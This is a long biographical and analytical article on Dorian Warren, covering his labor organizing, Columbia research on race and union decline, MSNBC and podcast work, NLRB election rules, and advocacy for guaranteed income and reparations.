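# Dorian Warren, political scientist and organizer: his career and ideas

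## Career in organizing, universities and broadcasting

Dorian T. Warren (born 1976) is an American political scientist and organizer. His research and activism concern how people with little money or standing gain a say at work and in government. He and the immigration advocate Lorella Praeli are co-presidents of Community Change, a national organization based in Washington that works with local groups in low-income communities, and of its sister organization, Community Change Action. Earlier he worked for a hotel workers' union, taught at the University of Chicago and Columbia University, and hosted programs for the cable news channel MSNBC. He also co-founded the Economic Security Project to promote cash payments.

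Most accounts of Warren's life come from organizations that have employed him, funded him or given him a seat on their boards, and are meant to recommend him. The main unfriendly account, *Dorian Warren*, comes from InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, but it takes many of its dates from Warren's own LinkedIn page, so it is of little use for checking them independently. Columbia's departmental pages and news reports from the time are more reliable.

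### Organizing in Chicago and New Haven

Warren grew up on the South Side of Chicago. His mother taught elementary school and was active in the Chicago Teachers Union, as theGrio, a news site for Black readers, reported in 2013. He and his colleagues trace his politics to a strike. *Center for Community Change Announces Dorian Warren as Next President* (Bello, 2018) reports that he walked the picket line with her when he was seven. At 16 he joined high school classmates in a protest over an incident of police brutality. He also spent Saturday mornings at the public forum of Jesse Jackson's civil rights organization, the Rainbow PUSH Coalition. He likens the forum to a political church, according to the Ford Foundation's *Dorian Warren the organizer*.

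While earning his bachelor's degree at the University of Illinois, Warren helped build a multiracial alliance of students against the university's Native American mascot, which was dropped in 2007, long after he had left. He worked on Jesse Jackson Jr.'s first campaign for Congress in 1995 and interned at the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups.

The student campaign was an early exercise in community organizing, which means bringing people with a shared grievance into a lasting group that acts together and develops its own leaders. Charity and legal advocacy don't develop leaders in this way. A lawyer who sues a landlord may get the heating fixed sooner than a tenants' meeting would, but the tenants still have no organization when the case ends. An organizer knocks on doors, finds out what angers people, brings them to a meeting and looks for those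 whom others will follow. The group then picks a demand it has some chance of winning and uses the victory to recruit. The work is slow and depends on many conversations.

Warren went on to Yale for graduate study in political science and became his department's lead organizer in a drive for a union that could bargain over graduate students' paid teaching. Bello calls his campaign successful, but it succeeded in recruiting members, not in winning recognition from the university. Graduate workers won that much later, after a vote in 2023.

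After three years in New Haven he moved back to Chicago and joined the staff of the hotel workers' union. He was one of the organizers of a campaign that prepared 7,000 workers for a strike at 30 downtown hotels. According to the Ford Foundation, housekeepers, mostly women of color, led the negotiations with their employers. He has described the experience as life-changing, and told Bello, "I learned what it takes to create strong movement organizations." The Ford Foundation's profile places the union job after his doctorate, but he probably held it before finishing the degree, since he was at the University of Notre Dame on a dissertation fellowship by the 2003–04 academic year and did not finish at Yale until 2005.

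Hotels illustrate what Warren and other labor scholars mean by worker power, which is workers' ability to win better pay and conditions by acting together or by being able to refuse a bad job. A housekeeper who objects alone to cleaning more rooms per shift risks her job and changes nothing. If thousands of housekeepers, cooks and porters are ready to walk out of 30 hotels on the same day, the owners stand to lose much of their business. An owner who believes the threat has a reason to settle before anyone walks out, so the months of preparation matter as much as the strike. Workers can refuse a bad job without a union if they have savings, another employer to go to or income from elsewhere, which is relevant to Warren's later case for unconditional cash.

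Warren was presenting these ideas to the public before he had his doctorate. In February 2004 he lectured on the civil rights and labor movements at Youngstown State University in Ohio, where he told the audience that "citizenship shouldn't stop at the workplace door." Viviano reported in *YSU Speaker seeks union equality* that Warren believed unions grew fastest in the 1930s, when the Congress of Industrial Organizations, then a new federation of industrial unions, took up housing and Black voting rights as well as wages. He said membership began to fall in the 1950s and 1960s, once unions narrowed their aims.

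The lecture was more precise about hiring. In the building trades, workers enter through apprenticeships, and union leaders decide who gets in and who gets the jobs, which leaves room for nepotism and prejudice. Warren said that women made up 2 percent of members among 13 trades unions in the 1990s. Hotels, hospitals and restaurants hire their workers directly, so the union has to accept the workforce as it is, and most workers in those industries are women and minorities. Who controls hiring therefore explains the difference between the unions, and anyone can check this trade by trade. The historical claim that narrower aims caused the decline of American unions is less precise. Much else changed for unions between the 1930s and the 1960s, including labor law and the resistance of employers, so the timing alone cannot establish the cause.

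### The University of Chicago and Columbia

Warren went from Notre Dame to the University of Chicago in 2004, first as a postdoctoral researcher and then as visiting faculty at its Harris School of Public Policy. He received his doctorate from Yale in 2005 for a dissertation on race and labor organizing.

Warren joined Columbia in the 2006–07 academic year as an assistant professor, in a post shared by the political science department and the School of International and Public Affairs, according to Columbia University's *Ten Join Faculty*. He was also an affiliate of the university's Institute for Research in African-American Studies. His departmental biography, Columbia University's *Dorian T. Warren*, still listed him as an assistant professor when the department was posting its office hours for spring 2012. By January 2013 theGrio was calling him an associate professor, so he was most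 likely promoted in 2012. InfluenceWatch lists him as an associate professor from 2006 to 2015, which is wrong for roughly the first six years. Its end date agrees with Bello, who counts nine years at Columbia, and with Community Change, which credits him with "over a decade" of teaching across the two universities.

Columbia described his specialty as inequality and American politics, with a focus on "the political organization of marginalized groups." He co-directed the university's Program on Labor Law and Policy and published in journals including the *Du Bois Review* and the *University of Pennsylvania Journal of Labor and Employment Law*. In October 2010 he helped convene the first conference of the Elites Research Network, where, according to Columbia University's *Network Scrutinizes Elites*, political scientists, economists, historians and sociologists discussed how to study the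 powerful. Warren told *The New York Times* that rising wealth inequality had made it necessary to look closely at the richest one percent.

He kept up his ties to organizers throughout. In 2012 he spoke on a panel at Facing Race, a conference on racial justice. Race Forward's *Dorian Warren* describes the panel as covering how to build "real and lasting worker power" and the lessons of the previous decade's work by labor unions and worker centers, which are local organizations that help low-wage workers, most of whom have no union. When theGrio profiled him the next year, he sat on the boards of the Center for Community Change (now Community Change), the Applied Research Center, which studied race, and the Model Alliance, which campaigns for the labor rights of fashion models.

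### The move to full-time advocacy

In 2016 Warren became president of the Center for Community Change Action and vice president of the Center for Community Change, whose board he had joined in 2008 and later chaired. The Ford Foundation describes the move as a return to hands-on work "after years of writing and talking about issues," though this does not explain why he left Columbia the year before. He also co-founded the Economic Security Project in 2016, while still a fellow at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. He became president of Community Change in November 2018 and began sharing the post with Praeli in 2021.

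He has needed two titles at each stage because American tax law treats charities and political groups differently, and there is one organization of each kind. Community Change is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but the law limits how much it may lobby and forbids it to support or oppose any candidate for office. Community Change Action is its legally separate political arm. InfluenceWatch identifies it as a 501(c)(4), named after the section of the tax code that covers such groups. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit for its cause and may back candidates as long as electioneering is not its main activity, but gifts to it are not deductible.

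Suppose parents in Ohio want the state to spend more on child care. The charity can publish research on what care costs, register the parents' neighbors to vote and train the parents to run meetings. It can also do some lobbying for a bill. If the parents want to tell their neighbors which candidate for governor to choose, the political arm must provide the money and staff time. Many American advocacy groups pair a charity with a political arm, and the same people often run both, as Warren and Praeli do.

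### Broadcasting

Warren's work in the news media grew out of his research. In 2010 a zoning committee of the Chicago City Council approved plans for a Walmart on the South Side, and he discussed the decision with *The New York Times* and on Bloomberg Television. He was then writing a book on the movement against Walmart, according to Columbia University's *Warren on Wal-Mart Urban Push*.

Melissa Harris-Perry, a political scientist and a friend of Warren's from graduate school, had a program on MSNBC, and she and another host, Chris Hayes, asked him to appear on the channel. By January 2013 he had a regular slot there and had just served as a political contributor to the inauguration coverage of BET, a network for Black audiences. InfluenceWatch dates his formal position as an MSNBC contributor to 2014–2016. He also filled in as host of "Melissa Harris-Perry" and "Now with Alex Wagner."

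Warren got his own program, "Nerding Out," when MSNBC announced Shift, an online video platform, on December 15, 2014. MSNBC planned a dozen shows for narrow audiences, on subjects that included technology, immigration, pop culture and green living. Wilstein (2014), in *CNN Spokesman Throws Shade at MSNBC's New Digital Platform 'Shift'*, gave the subject of Warren's show as "political policies and strategies" and reported that a CNN spokesman was already predicting a short life for Shift. Warren hosted the weekly show and was its co-executive producer, so he could choose the questions, which guests on cable panels usually can't do. Community Change describes the format as an academic look at current events from angles "beyond the obvious."

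Warren and Harris-Perry kept working together after both had left MSNBC. By 2018 they were hosting a series of live events called "Freedom on Tap" (Bello 2018, *Dorian Warren Steps into Role as President of Newly- Renamed Community Change*). In 2020 they started "System Check," a podcast for the progressive magazine *The Nation*, in which they took stories in the news and asked which standing rules and institutions had produced them. "How Georgia Turned Blue," released on November 13, 2020, ten days after the presidential election, attributed the Democratic victory in Georgia to a gifted leader, a new model of organizing and years of work. Later that month, "Why Are People Poor?" looked for the causes of poverty in the economic and political system, and "It's Time America Abolished Poverty" followed a week later with remedies. In "Political Violence Is No Anomaly in American History," released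 on January 8, 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, the hosts argued that violence and the threat of it had long served to suppress Black political power. The Nation's *Dorian T. Warren* lists all four episodes.

Broadcasting let Warren put a historical argument in front of listeners while they were still trying to make sense of the event, which he could not have done in a journal. He could also say what should happen next, which academic articles tend to leave to a cautious last paragraph. But a journal referee reading "How Georgia Turned Blue" would have asked how much of the result came from organizing and how much from new residents, suburban voters who had changed sides, or the candidates themselves. Two old friends with similar politics, talking to the audience of a progressive magazine, were under less pressure to answer. The programs are good evidence of what Warren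 thinks and how he explains it to people outside universities, but readers have to go to the research for the evidence behind the claims.

The two worked together again in 2022 and 2023 on "Deep Dive," a series within "The Takeaway," the daily national radio program that Harris-Perry hosted for the New York public station WNYC. Episodes covered the death penalty, sex work and police abolition. The series ended with "The Takeaway," which New York Public Radio canceled after 15 years, as Harris-Perry told listeners in WNYC Studios' *Producer Appreciation Weeks*. The station's parent set the last broadcast for June 2, 2023.

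## Research on race and the strength of unions

In his academic work, Warren asks why American unions became weak and which workers this has hurt. In the mid-1950s about one in three American workers belonged to a union. Warren reports in *The Politics of Labor Policy Reform* (2011) that by 2010 union density, the share of employed workers who belong to a union, had fallen to 11.9 percent overall and 6.9 percent in the private sector. He gives more weight to politics, and especially to the way American politics has sorted workers by race, than to the familiar explanations of imports, automation and factory closings, though he accepts that these matter.

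Warren began by studying unions themselves in his Yale dissertation, *A New Labor Movement for a New Century?*, which examined how far they had taken in the workers they used to neglect. He later reported some of its results with Kate Bronfenbrenner, a labor researcher at Cornell University. In *Race, Gender, and the Rebirth of Trade Unionism*, Bronfenbrenner and Warren (2007) wrote that unions spent on average only 10 percent of their resources on organizing. A 2003 survey of national unions also showed that women, immigrants and workers of color held far fewer staff and leadership posts than their share of the membership would predict.

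### A racialized political economy

Warren set out his general argument in *The American Labor Movement in the Age of Obama* (2010). He describes the United States as a racialized political economy, one in which politics and markets together sort workers by race and so affect what unions can achieve.

The argument starts from the fact that governments write the rules of the labor market. The law determines who may form a union, what employers may do to stop them, and the penalties for breaking the law. US labor law has no civil fines for an employer who illegally fires an organizer, so a company may find it cheaper to fire her and pay her lost wages later than to bargain with a union for years.

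The rules also differ by region, because the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let each state ban contracts that require all the workers in a unionized workplace to pay dues. Most Southern states did so. A union there has to bargain for everyone in the workplace, including those who pay nothing. Warren connects this geography to race in *Politics, Race, and the Future of the U.S. Labor Movement*, a short 2013 summary of his argument. Unions are weakest in the states that once had plantation economies, where low-wage work has been normal ever since.

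Warren uses General Motors and Walmart to show how the national economy changed. In the middle of the 20th century, when General Motors was the typical big employer, the unions of the Congress of Industrial Organizations recruited many Black workers as well as white ones, and their wages and benefits brought many of them into the middle class. Walmart, which became the largest private employer, sells cheap goods made abroad and took its employment practices from the low-wage, anti-union South. Black and Latino workers still have lower pay, worse benefits and more unemployment, even though no law now reserves the better jobs for white workers.

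The two companies differ in too many ways for the contrast to isolate the effect of race. A car plant employs thousands of workers in one place, and a strike there can stop production elsewhere. Walmart can lose a store for a month without much harm, so it would be hard to organize even if all its workers were white.

Figures on union density give the argument better support. In 1983, 27.1 percent of Black workers and 19.2 percent of white workers belonged to unions. By 2006 the figures were 14.5 and 12.1 percent. Density fell by nearly 13 percentage points among Black workers and by seven among white workers, but Black density had started higher, and the proportional declines were closer, at 46 and 37 percent. Among Black men density halved, from 31.6 to 15.6 percent. Bronfenbrenner and Warren also give 13.5 percent for Hispanic workers in 2006, which must be a mistake, because their own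 figures for Hispanic men and women are 9.8 and 9.7 percent. In 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put density at 11.8 percent for Black workers, 9.8 percent for white workers and 9.0 percent for Hispanic workers.

Bronfenbrenner and Warren attribute the heavier Black losses to the disappearance of unionized factory jobs, the privatization of public services and the spread of nonunion work in cleaning, food service and home care. That fits Warren's account, but it also fits a simpler one in which Black workers happened to be concentrated in industries that shrank. Comparing Black and white workers in the same industry and state would help separate the two. Warren could fairly reply that discrimination and public policy had put Black workers in those industries. Even so, the density figures can't show how much race adds to the effect of industry.

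### Why Congress did not change the law

The last step in the argument is that union gains in friendly states may do nothing to change national law, which has to change before unions can grow in unfriendly states. Unions remain strong enough in California, New York and Illinois to win higher minimum wages and rules that make organizing easier. But every state has two senators, however many union members live there, and a senator from a state with few of them has little reason to fear unions.

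Warren examined this problem in his 2011 paper, for which he interviewed union officials on condition that he not name them. Since Taft-Hartley, unions had tried five times to rewrite labor law in their favor, under Presidents Truman, Johnson, Carter, Clinton and Obama, and had failed each time. Under Obama they backed the Employee Free Choice Act, which would have let a union win recognition without an election by collecting signed cards from a majority of the workers. If the two sides could not agree on a first contract within 90 days, the bill would have sent them to mediation and then arbitration. It would also have tripled back pay for illegally fired workers and introduced fines of up to $20,000 per violation.

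Union leaders let Obama deal with the economic stimulus and health care first. In January 2010, Republican Scott Brown won a Senate seat in Massachusetts, and the Democrats lost the sixtieth vote they needed to end a filibuster, a delaying tactic that lets a minority of senators block a bill.

Many union leaders told Warren that they had lost because they had too few members, but he disagrees. When Congress gave workers the right to organize in 1935, union density was only 13.3 percent, about what it was in 2009. When Congress passed Taft-Hartley over the unions' opposition in 1947, it was 31.9 percent. These cases show that high density is neither necessary nor sufficient for unions to win in Congress. But 1935 was unusual because, as Warren notes, the Depression had temporarily weakened employers' political influence. He is also unconvinced that unpopularity explains the unions' failures,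 because 64 percent of Americans approved of unions in 1947.

Warren mainly blames the filibuster and an alliance of Republicans with Southern and other conservative Democrats. This explanation best fits 1978, when a bill with majority support in both chambers came within two votes of overcoming a filibuster. It fits Truman's attempt less well, since that failed in the House too.

The filibuster only partly explains what happened in 2009 as well. That December all 60 members of the Democratic caucus voted for the health care bill, so the same senators could have passed a labor bill if they had wanted to. One union official told Warren that the unions may never have had the votes of Blanche Lincoln of Arkansas and Ben Nelson of Nebraska. Both senators took a political risk for health care that they were apparently unwilling to take for unions. Few of their voters belonged to a union, so the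 episode supports Warren's point about geography more than his point about Senate rules.

On June 9, 2026, the House returned to one part of the 2009 bill when it passed the Faster Labor Contracts Act, which would send disputes over first contracts to mediation and then binding arbitration. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, in its *2026 NLRB Update* (2026), reported that the bill had support from both parties in the House but that its fate in the Senate was uncertain.

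### Local agreements and the choice of workers

Unions and their allies can sometimes get from a city what they can't get from Congress. In 2009 Warren and Virginia Parks, an urban geographer, published an article on community benefits agreements, binding contracts in which local groups support a developer's project in exchange for benefits such as affordable housing, living-wage jobs and local hiring. A developer who needs a zoning change has to persuade the city council, and council members listen to their neighbors and to unions. According to Warren's profile at the Scholars Strategy Network, he and Parks found that the strongest agreements came out of organizing campaigns willing to use conflict. This makes sense because a coalition has little to trade if the developer knows it will support the project anyway. Because the method depends on a sympathetic city government, it is likely to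 work best where unions are already strong.

Walmart needed the same kind of permission to open stores in big cities. Parks and Warren announced a book about the company, *Boxing Out*, but it seems never to have been published. Warren's profile lists his other books and articles but not this one.

A union usually gains the right to bargain in a workplace by winning an election. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, runs these elections in most of the private sector and handles complaints about them. The 2007 article argued that unions were looking for members in the wrong places, citing results Bronfenbrenner had published two years earlier. Unions won 35 percent of elections where most of the workers who would bargain together were white men, 53 percent where most were workers of color, 58 percent where most were women and 82 percent where most were women of color.

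The lead organizer's race and gender seemed to matter too. Unions won 69 percent of the campaigns led by women of color, against 43 percent of the others. When more than three quarters of the workers were also women of color, the rate was 89 percent. Bronfenbrenner and Warren concluded that unions should spend more on organizing women of color, particularly in the South, and put more of them in charge of campaigns. They did not want unions to give up on white men. They also warned that, even in the right workplace, a campaign needs an active committee of workers and volunteers from the union's existing membership.

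These win rates come from very different workplaces. Women of color often work in hospitals, nursing homes and hotels like the ones in Chicago where Warren had organized. Factory managers can tell workers before a vote that the plant could move to Mexico, but a hotel can't move. Unions also choose when to ask for an election. If a union goes to a vote at a nursing home only when nearly everyone has signed a card, it will usually win there whoever the workers are. The figures for organizers have the same problem, since the unions that promote women of color may also plan their campaigns well. A fairer test would compare elections at similar employers in the same industry.

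Some of the advice is still sound despite this objection. A union that wants more members can reasonably organize where unions tend to win, even if it doesn't know why they win there, although its win rate will probably fall once it has used up the best prospects. But the objection does apply to hiring. If the industry explains the 89 percent, a woman of color who takes over a campaign at a car-parts plant will win no more often than the man she replaced. Fairness is a good reason to promote her anyway, but the win rates don't show that doing so would bring in more members.

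### When employers break the law

Bronfenbrenner and Warren went on to study what employers do before a union election. The vote took place some weeks after workers or their union petitioned for an election, and unions have long complained that employers use those weeks to frighten workers. Some of what employers do, such as threatening to close the plant or firing a worker for union activity, is an unfair labor practice, the term for conduct by an employer or union that US labor law forbids.

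Earlier researchers had dated these offenses by the day someone filed a charge, which can be up to six months after the event. In *The Empirical Case for Streamlining the NLRB Certification Process*, Bronfenbrenner and Warren (2011) looked for the date of the event itself. They had a random sample of 1,000 elections held from 1999 to 2003, but finding the dates meant reading testimony, settlements and court decisions, so they did it only for the 2003 elections. The findings on timing are therefore based on 154 elections and 236 allegations.

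They report that 47 percent of the serious allegations concerned events before the petition. That row of their table adds up to about 46 percent, while the rows for all allegations and for serious allegations that were won both add up to 47. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion that employers often start early.

According to the NLRB's complaint, Hillside Acres in Willard, Ohio, began disciplining a union activist two months before the union petitioned for an election. The company gave her a written warning on December 6, 2002, disciplined her again three days later, suspended her the next day and fired her a week after that. The union filed its petition on February 6. By the time the workers voted, on April 21, the company had also threatened to cut wages and close the facility. The union won, and the company fired three more workers after the election.

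Bronfenbrenner and Warren concluded that the NLRB should hold elections as soon as possible after the petition. Their own figures suggest that this would have a limited effect. A faster vote would not have helped the activist at Hillside Acres, who lost her job seven weeks before the petition. It also would not stop retaliation after the vote, which accounts for about 14 percent of the serious allegations. About 40 percent fall between the petition and the vote, and even a quick election leaves some time for those. If every vote had taken place on the twentieth day, the days removed from the campaigns would have accounted for only about 19 percent of the serious allegations. Employers might also respond to a shorter campaign by making their threats sooner.

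Another argument for faster elections is that delay may lose unions votes. Bronfenbrenner and Warren cite Canadian research in which longer waits reduced the chance of a union victory. They could not test this in the United States because hardly any elections there took place within 20 days of the petition.

It is hard to tell how many of the allegations held up, because the table is inconsistent. It gives 25.7 percent as the share won through settlements or rulings by the NLRB or the courts, but the percentages in the same row fit a total of about 140 allegations, which would be nearly two thirds of the serious ones. The charges probably understate the problem, because unions file them in fewer than half of the cases in which they believe an employer has broken the law.

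The study also includes a survey of 562 campaigns from the larger sample. Organizers reported that employers fired workers in 34 percent of campaigns and threatened to close the workplace in 57 percent. These reports come from only one side of the dispute. The AFL-CIO, the Service Employees International Union and the advocacy group American Rights at Work paid for the 2011 study, and all three wanted organizing to be easier. The NLRB's case files are stronger evidence because they include the employers' replies.

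Employers object that quick elections are unfair to them. The law firm Taft argued in *NLRB Proposed New Election Rules Favoring Unions* that a union chooses when to file and will wait until it is well ahead, while the employer needs time to consult lawyers and make its case. The dates of the allegations in the Hillside study show that some employers know about a campaign long before the petition. They don't show that most do, because an employer who was taken by surprise would have no allegations from before the petition.

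### The election rules since 2011

The NLRB proposed faster elections in June 2011, the same month the study came out, and Warren has testified before the agency. This is weak evidence that he or the study influenced the proposal, because the NLRB had been trying to shorten the wait for years. In November its members voted 2 to 1 to go ahead with six of the proposed changes, as the agency announced in *National Labor Relations Board approves resolution for election rule*. A federal court threw out the resulting rule in 2012 because too few members had taken part in the final vote. The NLRB adopted a new rule in 2014, replaced much of it with a slower procedure in 2019 and restored the faster one in 2023.

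The differences are mostly in timing. The NLRB may need to hold a hearing before an election to settle who can vote. Under the 2023 rule, the hearing normally opens eight calendar days after the NLRB gives notice of it, instead of 14 business days, according to the NLRB's *Representation Case Procedures*. Employers have two business days to tell workers about the petition, down from five. Officials must then hold the vote on "the earliest date practicable." The 2019 rule would have added a wait of 20 business days at that point, but a court and later the NLRB blocked that provision.

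The 2023 rule has outlasted the change of president. In June 2026 the agency still included it in its list, *National Labor Relations Board Rulemaking*. The law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) reported that the federal regulatory agenda published that summer had no entries for the NLRB. Industry groups petitioned for new rules early in the year, but the petitions described by Meade, Paretti and colleagues (2026) in *Policy Week in Review* concerned other matters, such as compulsory meetings about unions and the status of independent contractors.

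Republicans gained a 3-to-1 majority on the board in August 2026, and Troutman Pepper Locke expects them to revisit earlier decisions on election procedures. They would have to write another rule to slow the election calendar itself. James Murphy, one of the three Republicans, had told a conference in March that rulemaking did not suit an agency that mainly decides cases, and David Prouty, the only Democrat, called it a "tremendous time-suck," according to Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Unlikely to Use Rulemaking to Change Labor Law Precedent* (2026).

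## The case for guaranteed income

The Roosevelt Institute, where Warren was a fellow, links his research on unions to his later case for cash payments. By March 2014 it was running a project on the future of work with the Columbia Program on Labor Law and Policy, which Warren co-directed. The institute's *The Future of Work in America* (2014) lists the project's goals as new ways for workers to organize, stronger labor standards, and better access to good jobs for women and workers of color. The list did not include cash payments. By 2016 Warren was proposing them and working on a broader theory of how public rules produce racial inequality.

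### Racial rules

Racial rules are laws, policies and practices that produce unequal results by race, whether or not they mention race. Warren developed the idea with Andrea Flynn, Susan Holmberg and Felicia Wong, first in a report, *Rewrite the Racial Rules* (2016), and then in a book, *The Hidden Rules of Race* (2017). Some racial rules exclude people openly, as the Jim Crow laws did, or in effect, as mandatory minimum sentences do. Others, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, bring excluded people in. Warren and his co-authors also count missing rules as racial rules. Before the financial crisis of 2008, for example, gaps in banking law let lenders use predatory practices that greatly harmed communities of color.

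Their best example comes from the New Deal. In the 1930s Congress created Social Security, protected the right to form unions and set a national minimum wage, but it left farm and domestic workers out of all three laws. The exclusions did not mention race, but the full report from the Roosevelt Institute (2016) shows whom they affected. In 1930, 41 percent of Black workers had jobs in agriculture, compared with 26 percent of white men. Among employed women, 63 percent of Black women and 20 percent of white women were domestic workers. The exclusions must have left out more white workers in total because there were so many more of them, but a Black worker was far more likely to go without protection.

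Historians disagree about why Congress did this. European and Canadian programs had often left out the same occupations for practical reasons, and Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau doubted that the government could keep track of such workers. Ira Katznelson, a political scientist and historian at Columbia, argues in History News Network's *The Blindness of Colorblindness* that the White House's Social Security bill covered both groups until congressional committees removed them. Southerners from segregated states held 17 of the 33 seats on those committees. His case is especially strong for union rights, since the government doesn't have to collect contributions from every farm to let farm workers hold a union election. Warren and his co-authors do not try to establish the motive behind a rule, so the dispute matters less to them.

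Flynn and colleagues define racial rules so broadly, however, that almost any racial gap must have one behind it. The term covers statutes, habits, personal prejudice and the lack of a law. It is most useful when they can name the rule and the workers it left out, and less useful for explaining the pay gap, much of which economists such as James Heckman attribute to differences in skill. They reply that racial rules have shaped people's schooling and experience too. They may well be right, but a government that agreed would still have to choose between spending more on schools and enforcing the laws against discrimination.

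The book also makes an argument about the minimum wage that complicates Warren's case for cash. According to the book, a higher minimum wage might help a larger share of Black workers than of white ones, but it would not change what put so many Black workers in low-wage jobs. The same objection applies to guaranteed income, because a monthly check would not change those causes either.

### The Economic Security Project

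Warren, Chris Hughes and Natalie Foster launched the Economic Security Project as co-chairs on December 8, 2016. Hughes had co-founded Facebook, worked on Barack Obama's campaign and published *The New Republic*, according to the Milken Institute's *Chris Hughes*. Foster had been digital director of Obama's political organization. The three promised $10 million over two years for work on basic income, Basic Income News reported. Warren said at the launch that he wanted a basic income for "every man, woman, and child" but that more research was needed on how to provide it.

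The first six grants, worth more than $500,000 together, went to groups with different politics, including the libertarian Niskanen Center and the progressive Center for Popular Democracy. Other grants went to Warren's think tank, the Roosevelt Institute, and to the charity GiveDirectly, which was starting a 12-year experiment with about 26,000 people in Kenya.

The project later backed trials in American cities, including the Magnolia Mother's Trust in Jackson, Mississippi, which began paying 20 Black mothers $1,000 a month in December 2018, according to the Economic Security Project's *Timeline*. The project also lobbied for larger tax credits. After Hughes called for the breakup of Facebook in 2019, the project started a $10 million fund to oppose monopolies. The project had invested more than $25 million by October 2022, when it announced its first board of directors in *This movement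 — and our team — is growing* (2022). Warren, Hughes and Foster joined the board with Wong and Aisha Nyandoro, who had founded the Jackson program. The Economic Security Project now lists Hughes as chair and Warren as a board member and co-founder, although event biographies still called Warren co-chair in March 2023.

### Cash for everyone, cash for some and guaranteed jobs

Universal basic income and guaranteed income are both regular cash payments that people may spend as they like and don't have to work for. A universal basic income goes to everyone, while a guaranteed income often goes only to people below a certain income. President Nixon's version of a guaranteed income, which failed in the early 1970s, was a negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose income falls below a set line.

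Universal payments and payments limited to poorer people can have the same result. Suppose the government sends every adult $500 a month and raises a lawyer's taxes by the same amount. The lawyer ends up where she would have been if only poorer people had received checks. But the universal program needs much more tax revenue, which makes it harder to pass.

A federal job guarantee would offer a paid public job to anyone who wants one. It would help someone who can't find work more than a small check would, but it wouldn't help a mother who wants to stay home with a new baby.

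Warren has supported all of these ideas at various times. In August 2016 he wrote a policy brief for the Movement for Black Lives, a coalition of more than 50 groups. In its section on basic income, reprinted by Basic Income News (2016), he called for payments to every adult and claimed that no other policy was large enough to end the economic inequities facing Black communities. Yet that same month, in an interview in Portside's *What a Black Lives Matter Economic Agenda Looks Like*, he named a public jobs program, the right to organize and reparations as his three priorities. The brief treats basic income as one way to pay reparations, so the two positions are compatible, but he evidently didn't think cash could replace jobs or unions.

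He has since emphasized guaranteed income more. At an event on March 1, 2023, recorded in the Aspen Institute's *The Promise of Guaranteed Income* (2023), he said that many people expect a universal basic income to replace food stamps and other programs, which would weaken workers. He had criticized food stamps in 2016 for their paternalistic restrictions, but he would rather keep them. He also warned in the 2016 interview that programs only for the poor lack the public support they need to survive. A guaranteed income with an income limit has the same weakness.

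### Dignity and unpaid work

Warren thinks people should be able to live decently whether or not they earn a wage. In the 2016 brief he objected to the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supplements low wages, because it depends on having a job. A man who comes home from prison and can't get hired receives nothing from it, though he may need money more than the people who qualify. A basic income would pay him from the first month.

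Warren also argues that much necessary work is unpaid. At the Aspen event he estimated the value of unpaid care at about $2 trillion a year, most of it provided by women, and compared a guaranteed income to a dividend on that work. The comparison is inexact, because a woman who looks after her father all day would get the same check as her brother who never visits. An allowance for caregivers would reward the work more directly, but officials would have to decide who counts as a caregiver, and Warren wants less supervision of that kind.

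Some of the people he hopes to help may not want the money. Roy Bahat, a venture capitalist who spoke at the same event, recalled focus groups, probably of truckers, in which many said they felt ashamed at the thought of getting something for nothing. A memo from the Brookings Institution recommends wage subsidies for low-wage workers instead, with targeted help for the neediest. Wage subsidies fit the common belief that people should work for their income, but they can't help the man from prison until someone hires him.

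### Racial repair

Warren's most ambitious proposal is the Universal PLUS Basic Income, which would pay everyone a basic income and pay Black Americans an extra amount for a set number of years. He proposed the supplement in the 2016 brief, and *A Universal Basic Income +* (2017), on the Economic Security Project's site, develops it further. Both texts call the plan a "grand bargain with white America." The 2017 text is unsigned, but the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò credits it to Warren in *Universal Basic Income, Racial Justice, Climate Justice*.

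The argument is that slavery and then Jim Crow made Black Americans help build the country's wealth while denying them a share of it. Even equal payments would correct some of this, because the same check makes a bigger difference to poorer people. A hypothetical payment of $6,000 a year would add 20 percent to an income of $30,000 but only 6 percent to an income of $100,000. The supplement would add reparations. White voters would have a reason to support the plan because they would receive checks too.

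However, the plan would give Black Americans only "slightly more" than other recipients, which might close little of the racial wealth gap. In 2022 the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances put median wealth at about $285,000 for white families and $45,000 for Black families. A hypothetical supplement of $100 a month for ten years would give a married couple $24,000, a tenth of the difference. A larger supplement would close more of the gap but make the plan less attractive to white voters.

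Courts would probably block a race-based supplement. In 2021 federal judges stopped debt relief Congress had reserved for minority farmers, and the Supreme Court has since become stricter about racial classifications. A supplement for people with little wealth would be safer legally, but it would no longer be reparations.

Warren made his case again in "Reparations and Basic Income," written for a 2017 Boston Review forum. The legal scholar Brishen Rogers, whose essay opened the forum, replied in *The Limits of Basic Income* that public jobs, investment in local infrastructure and broader social insurance would disproportionately help Black and Latino workers anyway. He wanted a multiracial movement to win better health care, child care and wage laws first, then turn to collective bargaining, and leave a generous basic income until later.

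Rogers is right that a movement needs power before it can win something so expensive. The order he proposes is less convincing, given how often labor law reform has failed in Congress. In 2021 Congress did send parents monthly payments through an expanded Child Tax Credit, including parents who had earned too little to qualify for the full credit. But it let the expansion expire after a year, so passing a cash program once is not enough to make it last.

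### Cash as a strike fund

In October 2021, Warren, Foster and Erica Smiley, the director of the labor group Jobs With Justice, published *Guaranteed Income and Worker Power*, which makes the argument for guaranteed income closest to Warren's research on unions. Its subtitle describes guaranteed income as a "permanent strike fund." A union's strike fund pays members while they refuse to work, and a guaranteed income could do the same for the large majority of workers, who have no union.

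A guaranteed income would let workers hold out longer without pay. A hypothetical worker has $1,500 in savings and spends $2,000 a month. If her pay stops, her savings last about three weeks. With a guaranteed income of $500 a month, they last a month; with $1,000, six weeks; and with $1,500, three months. The number of months is her savings divided by the gap between her monthly costs and the monthly payment, so each extra dollar adds more time as the payment approaches her costs.

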